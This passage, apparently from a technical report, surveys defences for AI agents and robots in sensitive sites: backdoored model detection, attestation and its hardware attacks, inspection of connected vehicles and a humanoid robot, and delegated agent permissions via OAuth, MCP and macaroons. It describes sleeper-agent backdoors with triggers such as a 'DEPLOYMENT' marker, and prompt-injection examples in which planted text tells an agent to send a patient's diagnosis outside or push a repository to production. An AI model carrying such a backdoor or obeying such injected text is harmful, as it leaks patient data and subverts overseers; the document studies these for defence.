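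A Safetensors file can pass every scan and still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave. The weights determine how the model responds, but no single weight encodes an instruction such as "send the patient's name to this address". A developer can build in a backdoor by training the model to act normally until a certain cue appears, and such a model can pass ordinary safety tests. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to be helpful in evaluation and to change their behaviour when, for instance, the prompt gave a different year.

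*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. A backdoor in the weights makes the agent call a tool when an ordinary cue appears in its context. In the hospital, the cue could be the words "night shift" and the tool could be one that sends messages. Filtering the input doesn't help unless someone already knows the cue.

A model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of only 20 fragments. Researchers therefore look for traces that malicious training has left in the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack*, which tries to make the model reproduce examples from that training. The scanner then searches the examples for recurring strings and ranks the strings by their effect on the model's output and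 internal attention. This works mainly for fixed triggers and may miss a trigger that depends on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to similar phrases.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found prompts close to a hidden trigger. The test model, based on Meta's Llama-2-7B, repeats a hateful phrase whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them produced the hateful phrase, but they would show an investigator where to look next.

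Another approach is to monitor the model as it runs, using a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on general examples that didn't contain the backdoor's trigger. The models came from controlled experiments, though, and an attacker who knows about the probe could train a backdoor to evade it.

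*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models with backdoors that switched their output from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't always control the switch, so removing them might leave the backdoor working. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, but a hospital checking a model would not know them.

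Using probes or examining internal features requires access to the model's weights. If the robot's model runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital can test only its answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) does this by comparing answers with a safe baseline and asking questions with known answers. It claims 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms on a published backdoored model, but that is weak evidence that the method would detect a backdoor whose cue never comes up in the questions.

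These tests can give a reason to reject a model, but a model that passes may have a trigger they don't cover.

### Measured start-up and the signed report

Attestation avoids the question of whether software is harmful and asks only whether it matches what the hospital approved. Measured start-up provides the evidence. It uses a security chip with a register, a small store of memory that software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend the register:

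new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and the measurement is the hash of the next piece of software. On the hospital robot, the process runs as follows:

1. When the robot is switched on, the register returns to a fixed starting value.
2. A short program in permanent memory hashes the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system), extends the register with the result, and only then runs the boot loader.
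3. The boot loader does the same for the operating system, which then measures the agent's program, its model file and its skills.
4. The hospital's verifier, a program on its own server, sends the robot a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs a report containing the register's value and the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
6. The verifier checks the signature, confirms through a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and checks that the number is the one it sent. It then compares the register's value with the approved one.

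If everything matches, the network can issue the robot the short-lived certificate it needs for its errands.

The method works because each piece of software is recorded before it runs. If an attacker has altered the operating system, the boot loader has already added the altered system's hash to the register. The attacker's code can add more measurements but can't remove any, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find additions that lead back to the approved value. The register's value also depends on the order of the measurements. Robots usually send a list of the individual measurements as well. The verifier recomputes the register's value from the list and can see which item has changed.

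The random number prevents a robot from replaying an old report, as the challenge at the pharmacy hatch does. A compromised robot could still pass the number to a clean robot and return that robot's report. To prevent this, the report can also include the public key that the clean software uses for its connection. The compromised robot doesn't have the matching private key, so it can't use the report for a connection of its own.

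With measured start-up, every legitimate update changes the register's value, so the hospital must approve the new value before the robot restarts. Otherwise, the gate will turn the robot away. The report also covers only what the robot loaded. If an attacker later takes over the agent's program through a flaw in it, the measurements will still match the approved value. Skills that the agent downloads after start-up won't appear in the report unless the operating system measures new files as they arrive.

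### Signed models and skills

A model's developer can supply the approved values. The developer hashes every file in the model, including its weights and settings, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The hospital checks the signature, hashes the files it received, and compares the results with the manifest.

The same check protects a skill between its scan and its installation. Some skill hubs only list skills that other people keep in their own repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could take over, affecting 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations. A hospital that recorded the hash of the skill it scanned would notice if the skill were replaced. Recording the hash of a tool's description would likewise let the hospital notice if the tool's operator rewrote it after approval.

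A signature shows who vouched for a file, so a backdoored model signed by its own developer passes the check. An old version also keeps its valid signature after someone finds a flaw in it. Besides checking signatures, the hospital therefore needs its own list of the versions it still accepts.

### Attacks on the hardware that signs the report

When the robot's model runs on a supplier's server, the hospital may want a report from that server too. Some server processors from Intel and AMD can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the server's owner can't read it. The processor also signs reports about the software inside.

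Researchers published two physical attacks on this protection in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in both, the attacker places a device between the server's memory modules and their slots. The attacks exploit the fact that the processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address identically every time. TEE.fail records the encrypted data and infers secrets from the repetitions. Battering RAM extracts secrets by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. A full fix requires changing the processor's encryption hardware, so a software update isn't enough.

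The TEE.fail attack can undermine attestation. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), it lets attackers extract the complete provisioning certification key from Intel's technology. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, so an attacker who has it could produce a valid report for software that never ran in the protected area.

*TEE Anchor* notes that a well-guarded data centre is harder to attack because the attacker has to install the device on the machine. But the supplier's own staff have the easiest access, and the hospital asked for the report so that it wouldn't have to trust them. A small supplier with servers in an ordinary office offers less protection than a large cloud company, even if both send perfect reports.

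*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes an attack that uses only software, without physical access, to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The processor uses this secret and the version of its internal software to derive the key that signs its reports. An attacker with the secret could therefore compute the key for the newest version and sign a report that the processor is up to date while it still runs the old, flawed version.

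## Inspecting robots and vehicles at the entrance to a restricted site

An attestation report covers only a machine's software. A robot or car also carries cameras, microphones and radios, and it may need some of them to move. This makes it hard to let the machine in without letting it record.

### Why steering involves recording

Many robots find their way with a lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distances. Suppose the robot is at position t and has turned by a rotation R. If a pulse sent in direction u, measured from the robot's own front, comes back from a distance d, it has hit something at the point

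p = t + dRu

The robot needs thousands of these points to avoid walls and people. It usually keeps some of them, because it works out its position by comparing each new scan with earlier ones. Together, the points form a three-dimensional map of the site. Cameras and microphones also record faces, labels and conversations.

A robot could in principle delete each image as soon as it has recognised the obstacles in it, keep only a rough floor plan and send nothing. But from the outside, a guard can't tell this robot from one that keeps everything.

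Cars with human drivers are a simpler case because the driver can steer with the cameras covered, but they may still record without the driver noticing. In September 2026, Norway's Home Guard used hired cars in an exercise at Oslo airport. The Straits Times' *Did Chinese cars squeal on Norway's military?* reports that soldiers tapping on a car's screen found videos showing who got in and out, which routes the cars took and which codes opened the gates of military sites. At least two of the cars were Deepals, a brand of the Chinese state-controlled company Changan. A lieutenant said in Dagens PS's *Kinesiska bilar filmade militärövning* that some of the gates required a key card as well as a code, so the cameras had captured one of the two factors needed to open them.

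TechRadar's *Soldiers' gate codes were captured by dashcams they forgot to switch off* reports that the recordings came from ordinary dashcams the soldiers left on by mistake. There is no evidence that any video left the cars, though a Home Guard spokesman could not rule it out.

### The Polish rule on vehicles

On 17 February 2026, the Polish General Staff banned all motor vehicles made in China from protected military sites and prohibited soldiers from connecting their work phones to these vehicles' entertainment systems. Other motor vehicles with built-in or added devices that can record position, images or sound may enter only if the driver switches off certain functions and the site takes its own precautions. Commanders should provide parking outside the perimeter where they can. Wprost's *Polskie wojsko mówi „nie” chińskim pojazdom. Wprowadzono zakaz* quotes the General Staff's statement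 at length.

The rule exempts military sites open to the public, such as hospitals, clinics and libraries. It also exempts the armed forces' own vehicles, rescue operations, and state and local authorities carrying out their legal duties. An ambulance with a camera can therefore enter during an emergency, even though its camera records as much as any other.

Press accounts disagree on whether switching off the recording functions is enough for a Chinese-made car to enter. Hürriyet Daily News' *German military bans Chinese-made drones* (2026) reports that it may be enough, while Interia's *Wojsko zamyka bramy dla aut z Chin i nie tylko* (2026) calls the ban on these cars absolute. The wording in Wprost supports Interia's account, because it limits the option to the "other" vehicles.

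The defence ministry later gave a reason that does not depend on where a car was made. Bejda (2026), a secretary of state at the ministry, told parliament that the criterion was whether a vehicle had advanced communications and sensors that could collect and transmit data. He also said that a vehicle needs a pass, which the person responsible for protecting the site may refuse, and that the soldiers on duty check the pass at the gate. This procedure does not include an inspection of the car unless someone examines it before issuing the pass.

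The army planned a closer check for All Saints' Day 2026, when it opens a car park at a training centre in Wrocław to visitors to the cemetery next door. According to Interia's *Na parking przy cmentarzu nie wjedziesz chińskim autem. I Volvo też*, staff at the entrance would read each car's identification number, whose first three characters identify the manufacturer, and note the licence plate of every car they admitted. Drivers would have to cover their cameras. The list of banned cars included Volvos built since 2010 because the Chinese group Geely has owned Volvo since then, although Volvo still builds cars in Sweden.

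The vehicle identification number is quick to read and hard to dispute, but its first three characters don't show which sensors or radios a car has, so a German car with eight cameras passes this part of the check. Covering the cameras prevents them from capturing images of the site, but the car can still record sound and its position.

The General Staff has also asked the ministry to create a certification scheme for information security. Gazeta Prawna's *"Chińczykiem" nie wjedziesz. Wojsko podjęło decyzję* quotes the scheme's aim as transparent and non-discriminatory checks on vehicles sold in Poland. AP (2026) reports that such clearance might one day replace the blanket ban. Bejda's answer suggests that certification would have to show that a vehicle's handling of location, sound and images can legally be checked in full and independently, since he said the ministry planned no restrictions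 on such vehicles. A certificate for a car model would also need to account for software updates, because an update over the mobile network could make the car record things that the tested version didn't.

### Other armies' rules and the question of proof

Martin reports in *Poland bans Chinese-made cars from entering military sites* that Britain's ban covers electric vehicles with Chinese components. This could be much broader than a ban based on where a car was assembled, because a European car can contain Chinese parts. Israel's military barred Chinese-made vehicles from its bases, and TechRadar reports that it later took back the ones it had issued to officers. Poland exempts its official vehicles from its ban, which is harder to justify if the concern is what a vehicle can record.

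Germany lets the security officer at each site decide whether a car may enter. The officer may bar a car from one zone but let it park farther from the sensitive buildings. Potter reports in *Germany Restricts BYD, Nio And Geely Cars At Military Sites* that the defence ministry is concerned about cameras, microphones, radar and ultrasonic sensors in any connected car, whatever its origin. Even so, *Der Spiegel* found lists of specific Chinese models circulating within the armed forces. Norway's army also prefers rules for individual sites, because it thinks a general ban would cause disruption out of proportion to the likely gain in security.

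A common objection to these bans is that nobody has published proof of spying. Potter cites a German newspaper that found no public evidence of any of the cars sending military data to Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry, responding to early reports of the Polish plans, said the abuse of the concept of national security must stop. Chinese companies deny spying, although Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeswehr will keine chinesischen Drohnen mehr bei Übungen nutzen* (2026) points out that Chinese law can oblige them to pass data to the security authorities.

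The reply is fair but incomplete. According to UNN's *Germany has banned Chinese drones and vehicles on military bases* (2026), the German restrictions followed a counterintelligence assessment that found the risk of espionage too high. But that assessment is secret, so outsiders can't judge its evidence. Even if no manufacturer spies, a site has a reason to inspect cars. If the soldiers in Norway hadn't looked through the menus, the next customer to hire one of those cars might have found the gate codes on its screen.

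### A humanoid robot in a naval port

On 11 August 2026, the Polish navy posted a video inviting the public to a parade of ships. It showed Edward Warchocki, a robot with a large following on social media, in the naval port of Świnoujście. Warchocki is a G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall made by the Chinese company Unitree. The navy deleted the video within hours.

Spider's Web's *Marynarka RP wpuściła chińskiego robota, teraz usuwa dowody* (2026) described the robot's sensors as modest, but argued that it was absurd to turn away a Chinese car under the vehicle rule because of its cameras and electronics and then invite in a Chinese robot with both. The Polish military also had no control over the robot's source code.

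According to the daily newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Grzegorz Lewandowski, the spokesman of the flotilla based in the port, replied for the navy that the restrictions on Chinese vehicles did not apply. Staff had brought the robot to the filming spot, he said, switched it on and off there, and kept it under control throughout. It hadn't walked around the port by itself or had access to restricted zones. The quay in the video was visible from the city's public waterfront and had appeared in official material before. He said the navy removed the video because of comments and speculation in the media.

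Lewandowski was probably right about the wording of the rule, which concerns motor vehicles. But its purpose applies equally to the robot, since the G1 can also record images and sound. He described sensible precautions that limited where the robot could look and for how long. The published video showed nothing secret, but that doesn't show what the robot's own sensors recorded. His statement, as reported, also didn't mention whether anyone had disabled the robot's radios or examined its storage afterwards.

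Cezary Tomczyk, a deputy defence minister, thought that nothing very bad had happened but that someone had clearly lacked caution.

### What the G1 carries and sends

The standard G1 has a lidar, or laser scanner, although Spider's Web told its readers that it has none. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) lists a Livox Mid-360 lidar and a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects in its picture. Kang Wei's user guide, *G1* (2025), describes the same equipment, and MIT lists a lidar and a set of microphones on its own research version. But Unitree warns in a data sheet that specifications vary with the configuration, so only a look at Warchocki itself would have shown what it carried that day.

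For *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) captured the messages that a G1 humanoid robot sent over ten minutes. They found that every 300 seconds it sent a status report to outside servers without notifying the operator. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes and contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the temperature and torque of its joints, and a list of active services. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adds that the user cannot turn these connections off.

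The evidence for spying is weaker than both papers suggest when they call the robot a Trojan horse. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors found software that captures sound, video and lidar scans, but acknowledge that they couldn't confirm it was used for surveillance. They give a data rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the connection to one server, but the status reports would average only about 120 bits per second. The higher figure may be a brief peak, or the robot may have sent something else. The shorter paper doesn't explain the difference. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI security tool that the papers recommend as a defence.

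### An inspection step by step

Suppose a contractor wants to bring a robot like the G1 into a naval port for two hours to examine pipes. The robot needs its cameras to find the pipes, so the port can't make the contractor leave them outside, as visitors to rooms for classified work typically do with their phones. The port has to combine several weaker measures instead.

The inspector first lists everything on the robot that can sense, store or transmit. The manufacturer's data sheet is a start, but the dispute over the lidar shows why someone should also look at the robot itself. Mayoral-Vilches opened a G1's chest and found a storage chip and a shielded WiFi and Bluetooth module on the main board. The robot's software can also provide clues. His reconstruction of the start-up settings includes a command whose name refers to a SIM card, so the inspector should also look for a mobile connection.

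A radio receiver can detect an unlisted transmitter only while it is transmitting. If a hidden modem sends one short burst every 300 seconds, an inspector who listens for a minute has a 20% chance (60/300) of catching it. Listening for five minutes would catch one burst, provided the receiver covers the right frequency. Listening at the gate will not reveal a modem that stays silent until the robot has left the port.

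Next, the inspector covers, unplugs or removes every sensor that the job doesn't require. The robot probably doesn't need microphones to examine pipes, and it may not need satellite positioning. Unplugging a microphone is safer than switching it off in a menu, because the menu shows only what the robot's software reports. An opaque cover stops a camera but does little against a microphone. The robot may be unable to walk safely with its lidar covered. Applying the Polish condition for cars, which requires the driver to switch off the recording functions, would then amount to banning the robot. The port could instead have staff carry the robot to the pipes and switch it on there, as the navy did for its film, or put up screens around anything the robot shouldn't see. Neither measure shows what the remaining sensors record.

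Network isolation is meant to keep those recordings from leaving during the visit. The inspector removes any SIM card and disconnects the WiFi and Bluetooth radios. If the robot needs a connection, the port provides one that reaches only approved servers and logs the traffic. Interrupting the connection isn't enough, because the G1 reconnects within seconds. The robot should also have its own network, because sound, video and lidar data travel unencrypted inside a G1's local network and any other device there could read them. A separate network protects the port as well. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors installed an AI agent on the robot's computer, and it looked for weaknesses in the manufacturer's servers. On the port's network, such an agent could do the same to the port's systems.

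Isolation has to cover incoming messages too. In 2025, tests for Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, showed that the Chinese manufacturer of its electric buses could in theory immobilise them remotely through software updates. According to The Straits Times, Ruter now monitors and can delay the signals its buses receive. Inspectors can't tell from a traffic log what a robot stores for later, and they may miss recordings hidden inside permitted messages. A robot whose language model runs on a remote server might stop working if it is disconnected.

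The malware check should cover the technician's laptop and memory sticks as well as the robot. Chip makers face a similar problem with new production machines, and their trade body, SEMI, publishes a specification for delivering equipment free of malware. At the port, the inspector would read the robot's storage from a separate, trusted computer, because malware that controls the robot's operating system could hide its files from a scanner running there. Like any file scan, this one can miss malware or raise false alarms. It also doesn't normally reach the small programs inside motor controllers, cameras and radio chips, where malware could survive.

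A malware scan can also pass a robot that is free of malware but easy to attack. Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues found a flaw in the G1's Bluetooth set-up that let anyone within radio range take full control of the robot. An attacker could use a flaw like this after the scan unless the inspector had disabled Bluetooth. Checking for outdated software is therefore also useful. The G1 they examined ran a version of a common robotics package that had been unsupported since May 2023.

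During the visit, an escort keeps the robot on the agreed route, makes sure the covers stay on and can press a stop button. A person can do this well for two hours, but can't see whether a camera is saving its images or a radio has come back on. A portable receiver would help detect the radio, though it has the same limits as any listening test.

When a robot leaves, the port wipes its storage. A G1's 32 gigabytes would hold almost 18 hours of video at four megabits per second if the whole chip were free, so a two-hour visit would easily fit. The Norwegian soldiers deleted the videos only after the exercise and, according to Dagens PS, only in the cars where they could. Deleting a file in a menu often removes only its entry in the index. Flash memory also spreads new data over different cells to reduce wear, so even overwriting a file may leave an old copy. If the robot has encrypted everything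 from the start, the port can destroy the key instead, which makes every copy unreadable.

The inspector can check the wipe by reading the storage again, but this won't detect a copy on a chip that the inventory missed or one sent out by radio during the visit. The contractor may also object, because a full wipe deletes the robot's software and settings along with its recordings. If the robot's design allows it, the port could instead lend the contractor a removable drive, start the robot from it with the built-in storage disconnected, and keep the drive afterwards.

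## Acting with someone else's permission

An AI system that has proved its identity and passed inspection often still has no right of its own to the site or data it needs. The hospital robot is allowed to read the delivery record only because a nurse is allowed to read it and has sent the robot on her errand. She could lend the robot her login, or the hospital could give the robot its own identity and let her grant it part of her permission.

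If a robot uses a hospital worker's login, it can do whatever she can do, including opening every record on the ward and changing entries. She has to change her password to stop it. If the robot has a separate identity, the database can check that it is acting for her and is allowed to read only one record until a set time. She can cancel that permission and keep using her own login.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026), who work for Huawei, list six requirements for controlling agents. The first is that an agent have a separate identity. They say an agent should never impersonate a user and should work only under a user's delegation. They equate unrestricted delegation with classical impersonation. The alternatives they describe limit a delegation to certain actions or resources, make it depend on a condition such as the agent's network, set an expiry time, cap the number of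 times agents may pass it on, or require several people to approve it.

### Granting access through OAuth

OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program use someone's account without that person's password. It relies on a login service (the standard's term is "authorization server"), which the database trusts to issue tokens. If the robot's delivery agent needs the delivery record, the process runs as follows:

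1. The agent's program generates a long random string and keeps it secret. It then opens the login service's page in the nurse's browser, with a request that contains the program's identifier, the permissions it wants (its scopes), an address for the reply and a hash of the random string.
2. The nurse logs in on that page, so the program never receives her password.
3. The page shows her the requested scopes, and she approves them.
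4. The login service sends her browser to the reply address with a one-time code.
5. The program sends the code and the random string directly to the login service. The service hashes the string and compares the result with the hash from step 1, so someone who has intercepted only the code can't use it.
6. The login service returns an access token, and sometimes a refresh token for obtaining new ones.
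7. The program attaches the access token to every request. The database checks who issued it, whether it has expired and whether its scopes cover the request.

The nurse can approve only the scopes that the hospital has defined. If the only scope is "read records", she can't limit the robot to a single record. Ibrahim and Li also object that a token's contents can't change once it is issued, although an agent may plan actions that nobody listed in advance.

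### Passing the grant to another agent

Suppose the delivery agent uses a second agent to plan its route, and this planner needs the bed number. If the delivery agent hands over its own token, the planner gets all of the delivery agent's access, and the database can't tell the two apart. Token exchange, a 2020 extension of OAuth, provides a new token instead. One way to use it is this:

1. The planner sends the delivery agent a token that proves the planner's identity but gives no access to records.
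2. The delivery agent sends this token and its own access token to the login service, and asks for a token that covers only the bed number.
3. The login service checks both tokens and consults its rules on which agents may act for whom.
4. It issues a token that names the nurse as the person represented, the planner as the current actor and the delivery agent as the previous one.
5. The planner presents the new token to the database, which can log the whole chain.

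Under the standard, the database bases its decision only on the nurse and the current actor, and earlier actors are named only as a record. The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token carries narrower permissions than the old one, since that depends on the login service's rules. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) therefore rates token exchange as fully supporting the tracing of a delegation chain but only partially supporting the narrowing of permissions along it.

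### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which bases its authorization rules on OAuth. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its 28 July revision, makes authorization optional. It recommends the following process for tools that an agent reaches over the web, while tools on the same machine take their credentials from the local environment.

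1. The agent's program contacts the tool's server without a token. The server refuses the request and returns the address of a document about access, ideally with the scopes that the request needs.
2. The document names a login service. The program fetches that service's own description and records its identifier.
3. The program identifies itself. The recommended identifier is a web address where the program's developer publishes a description of it, and the login service fetches the description from there.
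4. The OAuth process then runs as above, except that the program must also state which server the token is for.
5. When the one-time code arrives, the program compares the sender's identifier with the one from step 2 before it sends the code anywhere. Otherwise, a malicious login service could trick the program into giving it a code from an honest one.
6. The tool's server accepts the token only if the login service issued it for that server.

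Step 3 improves on the unchecked registration that South criticised, which the protocol now keeps only for compatibility with older systems. A web address at least ties the program to whoever controls that address. The check in step 5 is new in this revision, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. However, a login service doesn't have to send its identifier, and if it hasn't announced that it will, the program continues without the check.

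A tool's server also must not pass the agent's token to another service. If a calendar tool forwarded the token to the patient database and the database accepted it, the database would treat the calendar tool's request as the agent's.

When a token's scopes are too narrow, the server refuses the request and lists the scopes it requires. The program should then ask for a new token with

new scopes = scopes already requested ∪ scopes now required

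This resembles the staged permission Zhou and Zhang suggested, and it saves the user from approving the same scope repeatedly. But an agent that needs to write to a file once can keep writing to files for the rest of the session, so over a long session it tends to accumulate permissions that its current task doesn't need.

Many servers don't follow even the basic rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live servers, published before the July revision, in which more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. All 119 servers tested in the survey that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw.

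### Tokens that can only become narrower

A macaroon is a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a secret key and a message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the right tag, and the tag doesn't reveal the key.

The database makes the first tag from its secret key K and the token's identifier. Each new restriction then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

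t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

A holder has the identifier, the list of restrictions and the latest tag. To check the macaroon, the database starts from K, recomputes all the tags in order and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. If A₀ is the set of requests that the original token allows, and Rᵢ is the set that satisfies restriction i, the macaroon allows

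A = A₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Another restriction can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but it can't add a request to the set.

In the hospital, the database might start with the identifier "ward 6 records, token 9041" and compute t₀. The nurse's terminal receives the token at 07:00, restricted to her eight-hour shift. The terminal narrows the token's permissions for the delivery agent, which narrows them again for the planner.

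| Time | New holder | Restriction added | Latest tag | What the token opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Nurse's terminal | 1: before 15:00 | t₁ = HMAC(t₀, restriction 1) | Every record on the ward for 8 hours |
| 10:00 | Delivery agent | 2: record 12, before 10:15 | t₂ = HMAC(t₁, restriction 2) | One record for 15 minutes |
| 10:04 | Planner | 3: bed number, before 10:06 | t₃ = HMAC(t₂, restriction 3) | One field for 2 minutes |

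At 10:05, the planner asks for the bed number in record 12. The database computes the same t₃, finds all three restrictions satisfied and returns the number. If the planner asks for the diagnosis, restriction 3 fails. Deleting restriction 3 doesn't help, because the shorter token requires tag t₂ and the planner received only t₃. The planner could add "before 18:00" and compute a valid tag for it, but the token would still expire at 10:06 because the original time restriction still applies.

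If the ward has 30 patients with 40 fields each, a thief who takes the nurse's token at the start of her shift can read 1,200 fields for eight hours. A thief who takes the planner's token can read one field for at most two minutes. The planner's narrow token doesn't limit the wider ones, however, so an attacker who takes over the delivery agent can still read all of record 12 until 10:15.

The database must also refuse any macaroon with a restriction it can't interpret, because otherwise the restriction would have no effect. Another gate can check the token only if it also has K, which would let it create tokens too. Biscuit, a newer format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. A thief can use a stolen macaroon unless a restriction ties it to the holder's key. The tags show that a token descends from the nurse's, but the token doesn't name the agents in between unless each restriction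 also names the next holder.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has a permission and uses it for someone who doesn't. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norman Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. The system's billing file was in the same directory, and when a user who had no permission to change that file chose it for the output, the compiler overwrote it.

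To fix this, the user hands over a permission for the output file along with its name. The compiler then writes the output with the user's permission and the statistics with its own. The user can't hand over a permission for the billing file, so naming it has no effect.

This works because the compiler's code keeps the two permissions apart. A language model can't guarantee that separation, because prompt injection can influence how it uses a permission it legitimately has. Suppose someone adds a line to record 12 telling the delivery agent to send the diagnosis to an outside address. If the agent can read only the bed number, it can't send the diagnosis, but it could still send the bed number to the wrong person. The database would allow the request because the agent is permitted to read that field, so preventing this also requires a check on the outgoing message.

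In Ibrahim and Li's example, a planner assigns work to one coding agent that reads documents and another that changes code. A design document contains an attacker's instruction to push the whole code repository to production. The reading agent has no access to the repository, so it can't obey. Ibrahim and Li accept that the document may still affect this agent's reasoning, but they don't consider how that could affect the planner, which can grant repository access to the agent that changes code. If the reading agent includes the instruction in its summary as a normal requirement, the planner may grant that access for the attacker's purpose, and every delegation in the chain would be valid.

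### Taking permission back

At 10:05, the nurse learns that the delivery agent is behaving strangely and cancels its permission. By then the planner has a token too, and other agents may have received their own.

With token exchange, cancelling the first token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens derived from it. The standard treats each exchange as a single event and leaves the login service to track which tokens came from which. With macaroons, every derived token carries the original identifier, so the database can refuse them all by adding "token 9041" to a blocklist, but this also cuts off the nurse's own terminal. The database can cancel the delivery agent's branch alone only if the terminal included a separate identifier for that branch in restriction 2.

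Other databases that accept the token must also receive the notice. If notices take ten minutes to arrive, a two-minute token will expire first, but an eight-hour token issued that morning will keep working for the full ten minutes.

Ibrahim and Li avoid most of this by keeping the permissions out of the tokens. A central service stores a graph of who has delegated to whom, and the gate queries it at every request. At the next check after the nurse removes her link to the delivery agent, all agents beyond that link lose the access it gave them. They may still have access by another path. If a second nurse who is allowed to read the same record has also delegated to the delivery agent, the agent can keep reading it under the second nurse's permission, even though the first nurse believes she has stopped it.

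None of these methods can recover a bed number that the planner has already read or passed on.

### Two designs for chains of agents

In Ibrahim and Li's design, an agent may open a record only if an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads to it from a person who may open that record, and the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the record. The agent's authority is thus an intersection, as with macaroons, but the service recalculates it for each request.

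This design is also meant to meet the other five requirements. Delegation should govern how people and agents work together. The system should check every request against both the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it, and record each delegation and decision for later audit. Its decisions should take context into account, such as the time or network. Organisations should be able to reuse their existing access rules instead of writing new ones for agents.

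Ibrahim and Li prove that their addition leaves human users' access unchanged, and that every permission an agent gets traces back to a person who has it. The proof assumes that the set of rules is built correctly, and the design protects data only if all of an agent's requests go through the gate. They also let the organisation define when one permission is narrower than another, so the design alone doesn't ensure that each delegation is narrower than the last.

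The researchers measured how much time the extra checks added, using synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack with up to 786,000 stored relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, at most about a third longer than without agents. The mean time was up to 2.2 times as long as without agents, which indicates that some checks in the larger models were much slower. The researchers did not test the design against attacks.

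Dantuluri and Sundi make the stricter assumption that an attacker fully controls what the agent's model writes. Even then, the agent should be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it. They derive eight requirements. Each permission should be traceable to a human grant, become narrower with every delegation, work only for its intended holder and expire soon. Keys should change automatically, revocation should reach the gates promptly, and a tamper-evident log should cover every privileged action. They most emphasize the eighth, that something other than the model must make the access decision.

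They first built an agent system in which all agents share one broad token and the model decides whether an action is allowed. It failed against all four of their attacks: tricking an agent into misusing its permission, stealing a token, getting an agent to use more permission than its task needs, and taking over a sub-agent. The system was bound to fail, since they designed it without any of the eight protections. The relevance of this result depends on how closely real products resemble the system.

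Dantuluri and Sundi examined the Model Context Protocol and three popular frameworks for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of a model, and read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks met any of the eight requirements by default. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. The frameworks aren't presented as access-control systems, so developers have to add the controls themselves. The Model Context Protocol fully met the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly met several others, but it has no way to narrow permissions when one agent passes them to another. Dantuluri and Sundi score the protocol in two tables that differ on key rotation, revocation and logs, so the number of requirements it partly met isn't reliable.

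Their solution is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between the agents and their tools. At each delegation, it issues a short-lived token that grants fewer permissions than the last and is tied to the receiving agent's identity. It then checks every tool call. The broker stopped the four attacks and withstood 11 more that targeted its design. In 2,000 random delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when it had the shared token.

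These results show that the program enforces its rules, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a hospital. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that Dantuluri and Sundi delegated, and a real errand may need far more. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, but this was an easy test because a typical 256-bit tag has about 10^77 possible values. The reported 2.6 microseconds per decision is for a program running on a laptop, and a broker on a separate server would add network delay. The tests also did not include a language model.

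The broker can refuse only misuse that falls outside the grant, so the claim that it blocks the confused deputy also needs qualifying. In one test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the broker is only as strong as the authentication before it. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code.

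### When the user agrees and the site's owner objects

A nurse can't override the hospital's rules, because her permission comes from the hospital. If a customer sends an agent into their own account at an online shop and the shop objects, it is less clear who decides. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025.

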